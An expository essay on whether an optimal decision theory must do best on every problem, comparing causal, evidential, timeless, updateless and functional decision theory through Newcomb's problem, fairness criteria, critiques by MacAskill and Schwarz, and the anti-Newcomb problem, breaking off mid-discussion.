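# Must an optimal decision theory do best on every problem?

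## What it could mean for a decision theory to be optimal

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know exactly what will follow. Its basic object, a decision problem, consists of some options, some states the world might be in, and an outcome for each pairing of an option with a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with the example of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. The options are to study or not, the states are passing and failing, and "studied and passed" is one of the four outcomes. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the agent wants it, and examples usually use dollar amounts for utility. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities if the agent takes that option.

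A decision theory is a rule that takes a description of a decision problem and returns a choice. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the goal as a process that identifies the best available decision from such a description. They require the process to define what "best" means, even if nobody could run it. The obvious candidate is to work out what would happen under each option and pick the one with the highest expected utility. But a deterministic agent will only ever take one option, so the theory needs a method for imagining what would happen if the agent took the others. Sensible methods agree on most everyday choices, but they can disagree when somebody has predicted the choice in advance.

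A natural standard for the best decision theory is that it does at least as well as every other theory on every problem. This standard is harder to state than it looks, and the problem people first test it on is more than fifty years old.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. The clear box contains $1,000, and the opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor, often called Omega, has already predicted her choice. Omega put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Omega has since left, and the agent knows all of this.

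| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that Omega is right 99% of the time.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the expected value of what they would cause. The agent's choice can't change what is in the box, so the probability *p* that it is full is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes whatever the value of *p*. Omega has usually predicted this and left the box empty, so she usually leaves with $1,000.

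Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had done them, using probabilities conditional on the act. Given that an agent one-boxes, the box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, she has a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000, for an expected value of $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box, and would do so with any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time.

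EDT does badly in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Refraining is evidence that one doesn't have the lesion, so on the standard version of EDT one refrains and gives up a pleasure for no benefit. Some refinements of EDT avoid this, but they lead to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The remaining three theories are attempts to justify both one-boxing and smoking.

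Timeless decision theory (TDT) comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a 2009 blog post, summarizes it as choosing as though controlling the logical output of an abstract computation. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, represents this in a causal diagram where the agent's decision is the output of a computation, and both her act and Omega's prediction depend on that output. When she imagines deciding differently, she must also imagine Omega predicting differently, so she takes one box. The lesion does not depend on that computation, so she smokes.

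Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in the 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai pictures the agent as a program and the world as a larger program that calls it, perhaps in several places. The agent picks the output that leads to the best run of the larger program. In Newcomb's problem the larger program uses the agent's output twice, once when Omega predicts and once when she acts, so the box contains the million only if that output is "one box". UDT also omits the usual step of revising probabilities after an observation. In its later form the agent chooses a policy, a complete plan for what to do given each thing she might observe, and rates policies by her prior, the probabilities she held before observing anything. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example of why plans matter. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers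 her $10 or $20, but pays nothing if a simulation of her, shown the other side, would have answered differently. An agent who picks each answer separately may settle on $10 because she expects her counterpart to say $10, whereas an agent who picks a whole plan will say $20 whichever side she sees.

Functional decision theory (FDT), the most recent of the family, has the agent treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would yield the best outcome. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but anyone who understands calculators would expect both to give the same answer to the same sum. Omega's model of the agent plays the role of the second calculator. So an FDT agent considers only two scenarios, one-boxing with a box that is probably full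 and two-boxing with a box that is probably empty, and she takes one box.

### Dominance between acts and dominance between theories

The CDT agent can argue for two-boxing without using probabilities. In both columns of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. One act dominates another if it pays at least as much in every state of the world and more in some state, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

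Dominance is a good guide to choosing between acts only when the states are independent of the acts. Consider a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to ignore that studying affects whether he passes. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, notes that everyone accepts the need for independence but that they disagree about which kind. Causal theorists require causal independence, which holds in Newcomb's problem. Evidential theorists require that the act carry no evidence about the state, a condition that plainly fails in Newcomb's problem. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, defend taking both boxes but still argue that the causal dominance principle is false.

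"Dominance" can also describe a relation between theories. Theory A dominates theory B over a class of problems if A does at least as well on every problem in the class and better on at least one. Here the rows of the table are theories and the columns are problems. The two kinds of dominance can favor opposite choices. When the class contains only Newcomb's problem, two-boxing dominates one-boxing as an act, but every theory on which one predictably one-boxes dominates every theory on which one two-boxes, with an expected payoff of $990,000 rather than $11,000.

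Greene explains this by asking what an experimenter would vary. If she varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, two-boxers come out $1,000 ahead. If she varies the agent's theory and lets Omega respond to it, one-boxers come out far ahead. Both experiments are sound, but they measure different things. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) formalizes the second by scoring a theory *d* by the expected utility an agent would get if her decision theory were *d*. The result depends on how much the theory influences the prediction. If the theory fully determines the prediction, one-boxing theories win by $999,000 on the usual payoffs; if it has no influence, two-boxing theories win by $1,000. The debate about optimal decision theories concerns the second experiment, so it is about dominance between theories.

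### Four standards, and the theories they pick

Comparing theories over many problems requires some way to add up the results. Suppose there are three theories, Ash, Birch and Cedar, and three problems, with these payoffs:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 12 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Birch | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cedar | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

A theory is *uniformly optimal* on a class of problems if it does at least as well as every other theory on every problem in the class. None of the three theories is uniformly optimal, because Ash falls short on problem 3 and the other two fall short on problems 1 and 2.

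A theory is *undominated* if no other theory dominates it. All three theories meet this standard, but it is a low one. Cedar does poorly on two of the three problems and is still undominated, because no other theory matches its 7 on the last problem.

Ash is *best on average* if each problem counts equally. If problem 3 came up three times in five and the others once in five each, Cedar would have the highest average, at 5.2, compared with 5 for Birch and 4.2 for Ash. Anyone who uses this standard therefore has to explain where the weights come from. Birch is *best in the worst case*, since it never gets less than 5. That standard needs no weights, but it considers only each theory's lowest score, so Ash's 12 makes no difference.

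Uniform optimality is appealing because it would remove these disagreements. A uniformly optimal theory is also undominated, best on average under any weights, and best in the worst case. But whether such a theory exists depends on the class of problems. Without problem 3, Ash is uniformly optimal, and Cedar, which was undominated when problem 3 was included, does worse than both other theories on every problem.

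CDT loses to EDT on Newcomb's problem and beats it on the smoking lesion, so neither is uniformly optimal on a class containing both problems. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a person could outdo both theories by switching between them at the right moments. FDT matches the better of the two on each problem. The next question is which other problems belong in the class.

### Fair problems

Some problems clearly don't test how well a theory makes decisions. Suppose Ash got its 0 on problem 3 because problem 3 pays people for not believing in Ash. The score would be accurate, but it wouldn't measure whether Ash is a good way to make decisions. Yudkowsky's example is a predictor who hates one kind of agent. It inspects an agent called Quenya, finds that she follows some theory Q, and leaves her box empty for that reason alone. Her choice doesn't affect what is in the box. Anyone can write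 a problem like this against any theory, so no theory could be uniformly optimal on the class of all problems, and the standard would be useless. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory beats all others in all settings.

The usual remedy is to count only fair problems, in which the payoff depends on what the agent chooses or would choose, not on how she reaches the choice. The Alignment Forum's glossary entry *fair problem class* gives an example of each kind. An offer of $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y is fair. An offer of $10 for choosing X *because it comes first in the alphabet*, and nothing for choosing X because she wants money, is unfair, since two agents can make the same choice and get different amounts.

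Yudkowsky reaches this idea from a looser one. He calls a dilemma fair if doing worse than others on it reflects badly on one's rationality, and he adds that the agent must do worse systematically and foresee it. He then finds that this is not enough. In a variant of the smoking lesion, a gene causes both gum-chewing and throat abscesses. People with the gene always and predictably do worse than people without it, but not because they decide badly. He therefore distinguishes two kinds of problem by how they compute their payoffs.

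In an *action-determined* problem, the mechanism depends on nothing about the agent except acts she has already performed, as with a vending machine. In a *decision-determined* problem, the mechanism may also depend on what sort of choice she makes at a decision she actually faces, even before she makes it. In Newcomb's problem, for example, Omega consults her disposition when it fills the box, and she acts on that same disposition when she takes one box or two. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, but not the other way round.

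Two details of the definition matter. Chance is allowed, so a predictor who is right only 90% of the time can still set a decision-determined problem. And the test applies to the mechanism, not to the record of past results. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines: everyone who took the first was ill for a week, and everyone who took the second was ill for a month. It looks as if the choice alone fixes the outcome. But perhaps people with a different gene would have been ill for only a day on the second vaccine, and none of them happened to try it. (Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem fails the test too, because his predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who it foresees will decide by tossing a coin. Later writers mostly drop that clause.)

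Yudkowsky argues that no agent can systematically outdo a CDT agent on action-determined problems. For the wider class of decision-determined problems, he constructs an agent named Gloria, who knows the exact expected payoff of each possible decision and makes the decision with the highest one. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, she compares $900,000 for one-boxing with $101,000 for two-boxing, and takes one box. Each decision has the same expected payoff for every agent, and Gloria always makes the decision with the highest, so nobody can systematically beat her. This argument for uniform optimality on all decision-determined problems assumes that Gloria can know all the expected payoffs before she chooses. Skalse (2021), however, argues in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* that no theory can be uniformly optimal on the fair problems.

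A causal theorist can object earlier in the argument that only action-determined problems are fair. On this view, decisions exist to bring things about through acts, and a predictor who rewards the decision itself is no better than one who rewards the belief that the sky is green. Yudkowsky replies with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a stranded man in the desert and will take him home only if she expects to be paid afterwards. The man cannot lie convincingly, and he knows that once he is home he will have no reason to pay. She reads this in his face and drives on. In Yudkowsky's version, the trip would cost her $20 and the man would pay her $100, so she is trying to make a profit, not to reward irrationality. I find it hard to see her as contrived, and people do judge one another this way.

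Yudkowsky concedes that the case is not purely decision-determined, since some people blush more easily than others, but even a slight dependence on what the man would do means that it is not action-determined.

One can also accept Newcomb's problem as fair but deny that a theory should be judged by whether it wins there. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, reviewing the case for FDT, says its main premise is that the rationality of a pattern of behaviour depends on how good that pattern is for the agent. He contrasts this with the standard view, on which people who choose rationally can end up with $1,000 while nearly all of those who choose irrationally end up with $1 million.

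## Newcomb's problem and the argument that one-boxers end up richer

One-boxers have a taunt for people who hold the standard view: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? The taunt rests on the oldest argument for judging a decision theory by its results. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, takes a recent version from the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. It goes roughly like this:

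1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits its followers to the option that foreseeably does worse.
5. If everyone knows that a strategy will do better on average, it is rational to follow it, whatever CDT says.

Causalists don't dispute the figures, $990,000 against $11,000. They reject the last step.

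### The causalist replies

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published an early version of CDT in 1978, drew a different conclusion from the figures, which was that irrational people will get rich if someone is very good at predicting behavior and pays well for predicted irrationality. Lewis agrees in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), but prefers to say that Omega "pre-rewards" irrationality, because the money is in place before the act and the act doesn't cause it. He says two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there were no millions to be had when they chose.

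Lewis then asks whether one-boxers must accept the moral too, that is, whether a predictor could make people rich for violating EDT just as Omega makes them rich for violating CDT. Suppose Omega announces that it will leave the million if and only if it predicts whichever choice EDT forbids, and will leave nothing if EDT forbids neither. An EDT agent prefers one box when the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, since $1,000 is a thousandth of the million.

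- If EDT forbids one-boxing, Omega pays one-boxers. The million is then almost certain given one-boxing, so EDT recommends it.
- If EDT forbids two-boxing, Omega pays two-boxers, so EDT recommends two-boxing.
- If the choices tie, Omega pays nobody. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so they don't tie.

Each case contradicts itself, so nobody can set this problem for an agent who believes the announcement. On EDT, a choice is rational because the agent expects it to pay best, so an EDT agent can't be sure, when choosing, that the irrational option will pay better. Lewis concludes, with regret, that the debate is a standoff, since two-boxers can consistently think that the millions prove nothing and one-boxers that they prove a lot.

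Another reply is that one-boxers end up richer because they had better options. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends CDT, retells the story without boxes in a passage that Greene quotes. A psychologist stops someone on her way to the bank and offers her a $1,000 bill. Last Friday he predicted whether she would accept, and he put $1,000,000 in her account if he expected her to refuse. Her choice can't change the balance now, so refusing would only leave her $1,000 poorer.

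Schwarz points out in *Why ain'cha rich?* that a one-boxer who got $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000, and so took the smaller amount. A two-boxer who got $1,000 took the larger amount, because the only alternative was nothing. Schwarz compares the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" to advising people to fly first class because everyone in first class is rich. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow develops a causal theory from a similar idea, that an agent's rationality shows in how much wealth she creates in the long run, not how much she has.

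Ahmed accepts that two-boxing is best given the situation the agent is in when she chooses. He thinks this is irrelevant, because people who attend to such facts consistently do worse than people who ignore them. Schwarz replies that two-boxers do worse because they are given worse choices. If CDT and EDT agents faced boxes with the same contents, the CDT agents would always get $1,000 more.

### Turning the argument on EDT

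If the argument works against CDT, it should also work against any other theory whose followers foreseeably end up poorer. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, describes a case where EDT agents end up poorer this way. Mary must place one of two bets on each baseball game in a long series between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the games.

| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average |
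|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

With no further information, CDT and EDT agents would both bet on the Yankees. But just before each bet, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she is going to win it. If she hears that she will win, she compares $1 on the Yankees with $2 on the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, she compares losing $2 on the Yankees with losing $1 on the Red Sox. Being an EDT agent, she bets on the Red Sox either way, and over 100 games she loses about $70. A CDT agent reasons that his bet has no effect on the game, keeps betting on the Yankees, and makes about $70. (Arntzenius assumes that the CDT agent has no opinion about which bet he will place. If he knew that he would bet on the Yankees and heard that he would lose, he could work out that the Red Sox were going to win.)

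Mary's mistake resembles that of the student who decided not to study, since whether she wins depends on which team she picks. EDT usually avoids this mistake by using probabilities conditional on the act, but once Mary trusts the announcement, her probability of winning is the same for both bets.

In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2011) object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong population of acts. Ahmed also argues that "foreseeable" should mean foreseeable from the agent's evidence when she chooses. On that reading, once Mary has heard that she will win, the Red Sox bet foreseeably pays more. Schwarz answers that this scores theories by expected payoff conditional on the act, which is what EDT maximizes, so the argument for EDT would assume EDT.

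CDT and EDT agents do badly in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. An agent who can see a million dollars has no reason, on either theory, to leave the other $1,000 behind. Omega foresees this, so the agent finds the large box empty and leaves with $1,000. People who would take only the large box even with the money in plain view, as FDT agents would, nearly always find the million there. Arntzenius calls such people insane and says their wealth hardly shows they are more rational than everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares count the same result in FDT's favor.

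Weatherson's more recent example is harder for a defender of EDT to dismiss as a trick with evidence. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who can't see the coin then guesses how it landed. Before the game, the demon accurately predicted the player's whole plan, and it uses the announcement together with that prediction. If these tell it nothing about the coin, or if the announcement surprises it, it guesses at random. The player's payoffs are:

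| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, Down | 44 | 0 |

Any sensible player says Up on heads. On tails, an EDT agent expects the demon to have predicted whatever she does, so she expects an average of 34 from saying Up, because the demon would guess at random, and 44 from saying Down, because it would guess right. She therefore says Down. Her announcement always reveals how the coin landed, and she averages 42 over the whole game. An agent who follows Gallow's version of CDT says Up on tails as well. The demon learns nothing from her announcement, so she averages (40 + 400 + 28 + 40) / 4 = 127.

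The theories disagree only about what to do on tails, and their verdicts there don't depend on the 400. But the 400 determines which agent ends up richer. If it were less than 60, the EDT agent would do better on average. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't coherently use the argument from riches, though he leaves open whether defenders of theories like FDT can.

### Newcomb University

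Elga's one-act play *Newcomb University* (2020) dramatizes the standoff. Professor Causey shows a potential donor, Ms. Neutra, around a research building and puts his finger in every electrical outlet they pass, getting a painful shock each time. He explains that the outlets scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If an outlet predicts that the person will touch it, it shocks them if they do and gives them a slightly worse shock if they don't. If it predicts that they won't, it never shocks them, and it plays a pleasing melody if they touch it after all. The outlet's program is fixed before the person decides, and touching is better under either program. Yet nobody has ever heard the melody, and the only people who get shocked are experts in avoiding shocks. Children, cats and freshmen walk by unharmed.

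A week later Neutra visits Professor Evidentia, who takes out a stun gun and offers to shock her for her own good. The week before, a device on the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would do this, and if it predicted that she would refrain, it immediately gave Neutra twenty equally painful shocks. Evidentia doesn't know whether that happened. If she fires, Neutra's total is almost certainly one shock, and if she refrains, it is almost certainly twenty. Neutra remembers whether she was shocked and tries to tell her, but Evidentia covers her ears. Either answer would convince Evidentia that firing was pointless, so she would refrain. The device would have predicted this and given Neutra the twenty shocks.

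Neutra decides that both professors are irrational. They reply that their situations are the same in every way that matters, because touching an outlet is two-boxing and firing the stun gun is one-boxing. They conclude that anyone who would walk past the outlets ought to fire the gun. In a note to the play, Elga agrees with them. He suspects that the details distort our intuitions in at least one scene, since we may half believe that the outlets are ordinary outlets and the device is an ordinary smoke detector. In his view, a full defense of either theory must explain why the opposite answer is so tempting.

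This makes the taunt less persuasive. Causey's habit looks absurd because of its results, but judged by results, Evidentia's habit is excellent, since people in her care receive far fewer shocks. Anyone who finds Evidentia's behavior cruel is already judging choices by something other than average results.

### Success-first decision theory

Greene defends judging theories by their results but doesn't think the results favor EDT, because EDT agents end up poor when the boxes are transparent. He calls a theory "success-first" if its purpose is to connect rationality more closely to success. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug, and thinks the theorist should test theories rather than acts because rationality would otherwise be a strange handicap. In his view, if agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the ones who tend to do best should be the most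 rational.

Greene also rejects the claim that Omega rewards irrationality. Omega rewards predicted one-boxing, and a predictor who rewarded irrationality would set a very different problem. He says causalists who care only about the effects of acts should just accept that rational agents end up worse off.

Greene sets three conditions for a fair test of a decision theory. The agent's beliefs must be accurate, she must have unlimited power to calculate, and the problem must not reward or punish her for her theory as such. Similarly, a flu drug isn't ineffective just because someone poisoned the patients who took it. Greene also excludes predictions made before the agent was born, because her theory couldn't have influenced them and they therefore test whatever produced her.

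Greene criticizes three earlier success-first theories. David Gauthier proposed carrying out a plan if following it maximized expected utility at some earlier time. This favors one-boxing if the earlier time is before Omega's prediction and two-boxing if it is after, and Gauthier doesn't say which time to use. Edward McClennen's agents stick to plans they have resolved on, so an agent who first hears of Omega when she is already facing the boxes takes both. Christopher Meacham's agents follow the plan they would have bound themselves to on the basis of their initial probabilities, before they had any evidence. Greene argues that if these agents evaluate plans causally, their choice depends on the initial probability they gave to living before the prediction, and they take both boxes if it was below about 0.001. He thinks FDT may avoid this problem, since it does not rely on causation or time.

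Greene suspects that no theory does best on every appropriate test. He judges theories by their average payout, so he still needs to say how much each problem counts toward the average.

### Does FDT get more utility?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT gets more utility than its rivals because it matches the better of CDT and EDT on Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, and beats both in Parfit's desert. They also reply to the charge that Omega rewards irrationality. Suppose a predictor pays exactly the people who follow "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of picking whichever action comes first in the alphabet. The rule does very well in this case, and we can dismiss its success because we already know that it is bad in most other problems. But "this problem rewards irrationality" isn't enough on its own to reject a new theory, because whether the theory is irrational is the question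 at issue.

They add that even a CDT agent sees a difference between Omega and a lesion. Before the prediction, she would sign a contract that forced her to take one box, because signing would make Omega likely to fill that box. She would turn down a contract that forced her not to smoke, because it would do nothing to prevent cancer. FDT agents make the choice she would have bound herself to make, without needing a contract.

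The philosopher William MacAskill argues that the claim about utility is too vague to assess. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he lists the different ways Yudkowsky and Soares state it. In some passages they compare how much different agents get, in others the average payoff from facing one dilemma repeatedly, and in others the payoff "in expectation", without saying when the expectation is taken. MacAskill thinks they most often mean that an agent who runs FDT will get the most utility over her lifetime.

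To explain what is wrong with this, he borrows a distinction from moral philosophy between a *criterion of rightness*, which says what makes an act right, and a *decision procedure*, a method for deciding what to do. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly and would do better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and also that people produce more wellbeing if they almost never lie, without calculating each time.

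CDT and EDT are criteria for which acts are right. If the claim about FDT is that agents who run it do best, then FDT is a decision procedure, which is a different kind of thing, so comparing it with CDT and EDT is a mistake. MacAskill adds that which procedure does best depends on the world and on who is asking. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. But suppose she is about to face boxes left by predictors who are long dead. A parent who doesn't know what is inside will hope she takes one box, while a parent who has looked will hope she takes both. And in a world where FDT agents are burned at the stake, she would be better off following any other theory.

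He also says the best procedure for a human being would be a collection of rough heuristics, since nobody could carry out the calculations that any of these theories require. This is a weaker objection, because idealized decision theory leaves out limits on calculation by design, as do Greene's conditions. The example of the stake is also weaker, because no definition of a fair problem would allow it. The example of the parents is harder to answer. A defender of FDT has to say that the relevant time to ask is before the prediction, and a causalist will want a reason for choosing that time.

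Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, proposes expected utility by the prior for the decision problem as a more precise standard. MacAskill objects that this would require someone to order an avocado sandwich if she used to think she preferred avocado but has since found that she prefers hummus. Demski replies that the standard applies to policies, and that the policy with the highest expected utility by her prior is to order whichever she turns out to prefer. MacAskill's Bomb case is a harder test for this standard.

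MacAskill suggests applying CDT to everything, including acts, character traits and rules. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each do better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. He thinks betrayal can be the right act even though a person who cooperates is the right sort of person to be, for example because others can see her character and treat her accordingly. He denies that this makes one thing both rational and irrational, since the act and the disposition are different things.

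### Faring well and choosing well

Schwarz makes a related objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, his 2018 review. Suppose a man can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. FDT agents refuse, because blackmailers who can predict them will usually leave them alone. Schwarz says a man who is already being blackmailed should obviously pay, since he can no longer avoid being blackmailed. Among people who are blackmailed, those who pay do far better. FDT agents do better only if we also count how rarely they are blackmailed. Schwarz accepts that this matters to an engineer designing an agent, but he thinks a well-designed agent can still choose badly.

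Schwarz argues that FDT has rivals even as a design for agents. An engineer could build a CDT agent who is too proud to pay blackmailers and who cares what happens to other people. These motives would lead her to refuse the blackmailer and cooperate in many prisoner's dilemmas while still following CDT. She would still take both boxes from Omega, but he thinks such situations almost never arise in a world like ours.

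Schwarz traces the whole dispute to a disagreement about when two agents face the same choice. Ahmed holds that they do if they have the same information, and by that standard one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers do better by Schwarz's standard, which counts the choices as the same only if everything relevant outside the agents' control is the same, including what is in the box. FDT's defenders go further than Ahmed and group together agents who see different things in transparent boxes. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his own standard without begging the question, but he thinks nobody else can justify theirs without doing so either.

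He also disputes that one-boxers are better off overall. In an earlier post, *Poor one-boxers*, he said that causalists would like a version of Newcomb's problem that rewards two-boxers, but that one is hard to construct. *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* gives a candidate called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but a demon puts the million in the opaque box only if it finds that the agent would take both boxes *in Newcomb's original problem*. Everyone should take both boxes here. People who would two-box in the original get $1,001,000, while people who would one-box get $1,000. Schwarz says that without knowing more about the world, we can't tell which problem an agent is more likely to face, or which disposition will serve her better.

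A commenter on the post replied that problems like Newcomb's come up constantly, because people offer trust to those they judge trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity and their reputations, so it is unclear how often they face such a problem once we count everything they want.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered a mind reader who pays people for being two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, and excluded the case as unfair because the payoff depends on behavior in a different dilemma. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge, since both predictors reward a disposition. But in Newcomb's problem the agent can act on the disposition that Omega is judging, whereas nothing she decides in Newcomb's Revenge has any bearing on whether the demon fills the box.

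## The anti-Newcomb problem and the demand to take both boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares could set Newcomb's Revenge aside because the demon judges people by what they would do in a different problem. In 2012, a LessWrong user called drnickbone posted a problem that is harder to set aside. Omega puts $1,000 in the clear box as usual, then simulates an agent who runs TDT and faces this same problem. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the player's opaque box if the simulated agent takes only the opaque box, and nothing if the simulated agent takes both. Omega tells the player all of this except what the simulated agent chose, and it never examines the player.

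drnickbone's *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012) works out who gets what. A TDT agent knows that she and the simulated agent run the same computation, so whatever she decides, it decided too. To her this is just Newcomb's problem, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes, as she always does, and gets $1,001,000. So does an EDT agent, who can follow the TDT agent's reasoning, infer that the box is full, and take everything. The gap can be much larger than $1,000. If the clear box held nearly $1,000,000, the CDT agent would leave with almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

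In drnickbone's problem, the contents of the boxes don't depend on the player, whereas the predictor left Quenya's box empty because of the theory she followed. Everyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and everyone who takes both gets $1,001,000, so the problem is action-determined in Yudkowsky's sense. Even a causal theorist who thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair should accept this one as fair.

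A defender of TDT also cannot reply, as causalists do in Newcomb's problem, that the richer agents had better options. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. In the anti-Newcomb problem, the boxes contain the same money for every player, so the CDT agent gets her extra $1,000 entirely because of her decision.

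### Do TDT agents face a harder problem?

Some commenters on drnickbone's post thought that the TDT and CDT agents face different choices. Omega makes the same announcement to the simulated agent as to the player, so a TDT agent can't tell whether she is in the room or in the simulation. A CDT agent can tell, because Omega simulates only TDT agents. One commenter pointed out that she has this advantage because of the theory she runs, not because of anything she decided, and another added that Yudkowsky's definition of fairness doesn't account for this. By Ahmed's standard, on which two agents face the same choice if they have the same information, these two face different choices.

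(Strictly, a truthful Omega can't tell the simulated agent that it has already run a simulation unless it ran an earlier one, and so on without end. It can avoid the regress by saying that either it has run such a simulation or the listener is in one.)

Another commenter describes a variant that gives both agents the same chance of being simulated. Omega tosses a coin, simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails, and fills the box if the simulated agent takes one box. The TDT agent still takes one box and the CDT agent still takes both.

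| | Heads: box empty | Tails: box full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $501,000 |
| TDT agent | $0 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |

(This assumes that the CDT agent gives no weight to the possibility that she is in the simulation, where her act would cause Omega to fill the box.) The CDT agent still comes out $1,000 ahead, so the difference in information can't be the whole explanation. But the TDT agent couldn't do better by imitating the CDT agent, because if TDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty whether the coin landed heads or tails, and everyone would get $1,000.

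Someone replying to this comment blames CDT for the result. If CDT recommended one box too, the box would always be full, and both agents would get $1,000,000. By recommending both boxes, CDT costs its own followers $499,000 on average and TDT agents $500,000, so CDT agents are ahead only because they lose slightly less from CDT's mistake. Anyone who ranks theories by their payoffs would count that as a win for CDT. The commenter who described the variant thinks that the goal of doing as well as one can usually coincides with the goal of doing as well as anyone can, but that the two differ in such problems.

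A TDT agent might also try to escape by being slightly different from the agent that Omega simulates. Suppose Alice and Bob are TDT programs, identical except for a note in the code giving each one's name, and Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. Alice has to take one box. Bob sees that the simulated code isn't quite his, concludes that he isn't in the simulation, and takes both boxes for $1,001,000. The post's author answered that Omega could simulate Bob next time, and then Bob would fall short. The author also worried that programs that distinguish themselves from others this finely would cooperate only with exact copies in a prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob's inventor reasonably replied that each would face a near-copy in a symmetrical situation. But nobody in the exchange overcame the objection that Omega can set such a problem for each program by simulating it.

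### Kosoy's version

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who then wrote under the name Squark, reached the same problem through UDT. *Identity and quining in UDT* (2015) named it the "anti-Newcomb problem", and Kosoy added a link to the 2012 post after its author pointed it out. In her version, Omega fills the boxes by the usual rule but simulates a UDT agent in the player's place. A UDT agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while a CDT agent facing the same problem takes both and gets $1,001,000.

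Kosoy traces the loss to how a UDT agent works out which parts of the world depend on its decision. The agent looks for computations that match its own source code, which it can refer to by quining, a technique that lets a program contain a description of itself. When the agent finds its code running in Omega's simulation, it treats the simulation's choice as its own. Kosoy thinks this uses too little information. Someone who builds an AI and puts it in a robot knows where the AI is, and has no obvious reason to let it think it might be something else with the same code. Kosoy proposes that an agent should also take into account where it came from, and gives several formulas for doing so.

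Kosoy adds that a UDT agent who saw the problem coming would choose to rewrite herself as some other kind of agent. This would help if Omega still simulates an agent who has no chance to rewrite herself, because the box then stays full and the rewritten player can take both. If the simulated agent gets the same chance, she will use it too, and the player will find the box empty. Kosoy has the first case in mind. She takes it as a sign that something is wrong with UDT in its usual form, not as an argument for CDT.

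### When Omega simulates the correct theory

A theory that beats UDT on this problem is still vulnerable to a version in which Omega simulates that theory instead. Kosoy therefore imagines that Omega simulates XDT, which stands for whatever decision theory is correct. XDT can recommend one box or both.

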